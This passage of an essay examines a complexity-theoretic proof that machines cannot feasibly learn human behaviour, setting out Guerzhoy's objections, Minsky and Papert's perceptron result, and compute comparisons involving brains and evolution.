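Careful tests do find mistakes that people would be unlikely to make, such as when models that can help with advanced mathematics miscount coffee mugs. But van Rooij and colleagues make the stronger claim that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard" in their theorem, which is hard to believe. With the numbers used above, a system that does something human-like half the time in 1 per cent of situations, and guesses in all the others, beats chance by about half a percentage point. That is roughly 50 times the required margin. Language models appear to do far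 better with text, and even Karpathy's 200-line program learned to predict the letters in people's names much better than chance.

The theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no test of a real system can refute the theorem itself, and nobody can use it to work out how well a particular system performs at a particular size.

Behaving like people is also a stricter requirement than doing their work. Even a correct proof that machines can't learn to behave like people would leave open whether they can learn to do people's work, particularly when they can also learn from sources other than human behaviour, such as experiments.

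### Human behaviour has structure

A more basic objection is that the proof uses no facts about people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observed that it requires only that a computer can sample efficiently from the distribution D. The same reasoning, applied to the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, yet AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. Guerzhoy's reply was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

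Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, in which a machine has to learn to tell whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The machine only has to find one threshold, but the same proof would imply that this is intractable too.

He traces the mistake to the letter D, which stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D comes from Perfect-vs-Chance and can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on other distributions, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and the contradiction would disappear.

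According to Guerzhoy, the theorem's appendix requires Ingenia's method to work on every distribution. This makes the proof valid, but it then shows only that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, which computer scientists have broadly understood since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Van Rooij and colleagues need to show that all such methods fail on human behaviour in particular.

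Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most two variables. Showing that a particular formula is hard therefore requires examining that formula.

The same confusion undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because Ingenia has advantages over a real engineer. Perfect data make her task easier, but she must also handle any distribution, which can make it far harder.

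Another weakness is that Perfect-vs-Chance excludes only programs of length k or less, so a longer program might still predict the answers well. A method that finds only longer programs would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, but it might suit an engineer with plenty of memory. Hirahara places his result between proper learning, where the learner's answer must have a prescribed form, and improper learning, which is less restricted.

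Researchers have long had trouble deriving any limits on learning from NP-hardness. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that certain standard types of reduction can't produce such limits unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think it doesn't. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes this result and presents a way round it. Such proofs are therefore possible, but they are delicate even when every part of the problem is exactly defined.

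### Whether human behaviour is almost arbitrary

The best defence of the theorem is that people differ from image classifiers. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that a person can apply any belief to any new problem. In a press release that ScienceBlog carried, van Rooij gave the example of a conversation, in which someone might need to recall a remark from fifteen minutes, a year or half a lifetime ago.

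A learner doesn't need an example of every possible history, even though the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. The digit reader learns from 60,000 images, although its grid could show 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, different images even if every dot were either black or white. Guerzhoy suggests that the theorem's proof may implicitly treat language models like n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of the few words before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five words, so most of them will never appear in an n-gram model's training data. A neural network, however, can use what it learned from one sequence to handle another.

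People's responses aren't arbitrary, even though people can respond to almost any situation. A chess player facing a position that nobody has seen before will still make a legal move. Guerzhoy says it would be very interesting to prove that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, but that van Rooij and colleagues don't do so. They treat requiring the distribution D to be efficiently sampleable as a significant restriction, but it still allows a vast number of distributions that no person would produce.

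Someone might try to repair the proof by using unusual human behaviour, such as a clerk carrying out Turing's program with pen and paper. No machine could feasibly learn to predict the results from the clerk's replies alone, but neither could another person. If the data included the clerk's instructions, or perhaps just the written working, the task might become easy. Guerzhoy makes the same point about a person who encrypts messages with a secret key. A useful proof would have to concern behaviour that matters and is hard for machines to learn. It would also need to define "human-like" exactly and allow for a learner whose inductive bias happens to suit human behaviour.

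Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. In a later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem's conclusion but don't discuss his objection.

### What a valid impossibility proof looks like

Computer scientists have proved that some learning machines can't do some tasks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied perceptrons, networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Suppose one has to answer yes when exactly one of two dots is dark. It answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where each x is 1 for a dark dot and 0 for a light one. It therefore needs

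w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0

to answer yes to either dot alone, and

b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

to answer no to neither dot and to both. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must then be above zero, which contradicts the last condition. No amount of training can help. But the proof covers only this design, and a network with one more layer can do the task.

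Arguments about language models are rarely this exact. Guerzhoy sorts them by their conclusion about human-level language: that it is impossible for any computer, that it would take too much computation, that it can't be learned from a feasible amount of data, that a language model can't represent it, or that it isn't a matter of computation at all. Roger Penrose, for example, argues from Gödel's theorems that no ordinary computer can match human reasoning. Guerzhoy found that many of the other arguments are about learning, even when they appear to be about something else, and that none of the ones he could state precisely was close to a proof.

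In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text has no connection to the world the text describes. They pointed out that GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals" and expected that no pure language model could. GPT-3, a larger model released the same year, could do simple sums. Bender and Koller's wider argument about meaning may still hold, but they misjudged what a network could learn from text.

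### Intractable does not mean exponential

Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would not establish how much time learning that behaviour would take. An intractable problem has no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially, but many rates of growth lie between polynomial and exponential. Computer scientists used to narrow this range by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a version of SAT whose conditions involve at most three variables each, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

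In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). A computer had checked the proof, and researchers posted simpler ones within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose title describes a running time that grows more slowly than any exponential. P versus NP is still open and 3-SAT is still NP-hard, so the refutation doesn't affect the logic of van Rooij and colleagues' reduction. But NP-hardness alone doesn't show that a problem takes exponential time, and the hypothesis can no longer be used to show it.

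If n is 10,000, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹⁰ steps. A method that takes 2^√n steps, which also grows faster than any polynomial, needs about 10³⁰. At one operation per step, 100,000 Rubin chips running at their rated speed would finish the 2^√n method in 24 years. I use 2^√n only as an illustration, since nobody knows how many steps learning human behaviour would take.

In the main text of their paper on the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that learning at realistic sizes would take "astronomical" resources. Van Rooij and Guest write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI", or artificial general intelligence. ScienceBlog quotes Guest as saying that natural resources would run out first. Comparing the time needed for learning with the life of the sun requires a growth rate and a value of n, and NP-hardness does not determine either.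 These claims therefore never followed from NP-hardness alone, and the usual reason for assuming exponential growth no longer holds.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. This sounds worse than it is, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially, so the number of mistakes does too, even if the system is extremely reliable. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, and a system that is wrong in one in a million of them is wrong in about 10²⁴.

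### Brains that already exist

Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If people are physical organisms, a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, perhaps one planet among a vast number where it didn't happen. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an unlikely event. Anyone who rejects both options must also reject the claim that producing human-level language is intractable.

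The argument has two gaps. First, intractability describes how the computation needed grows with the size of a problem, while evolution produced brains of one particular size. The computation this took could have been huge without growing exponentially with size. If Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is roughly right, it was far more than any engineer could repeat. Second, evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't directly refute a theorem about learning from them.

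Children come closer to Ingenia's situation. They learn to talk and behave like the people around them, partly by watching and listening to them, and by Carlsmith's central estimate a brain does only about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is computation and give Ingenia every possible learning method "magically and at no cost", so her methods should include whatever a child's brain does. The comparison isn't exact, because a child also learns by acting and starts with what evolution built in. But if a computer can carry out the child's method with anything close to the amount of computing a brain does, then there is at least one feasible way to learn human behaviour, and the engineers' difficulty is that they don't know it.
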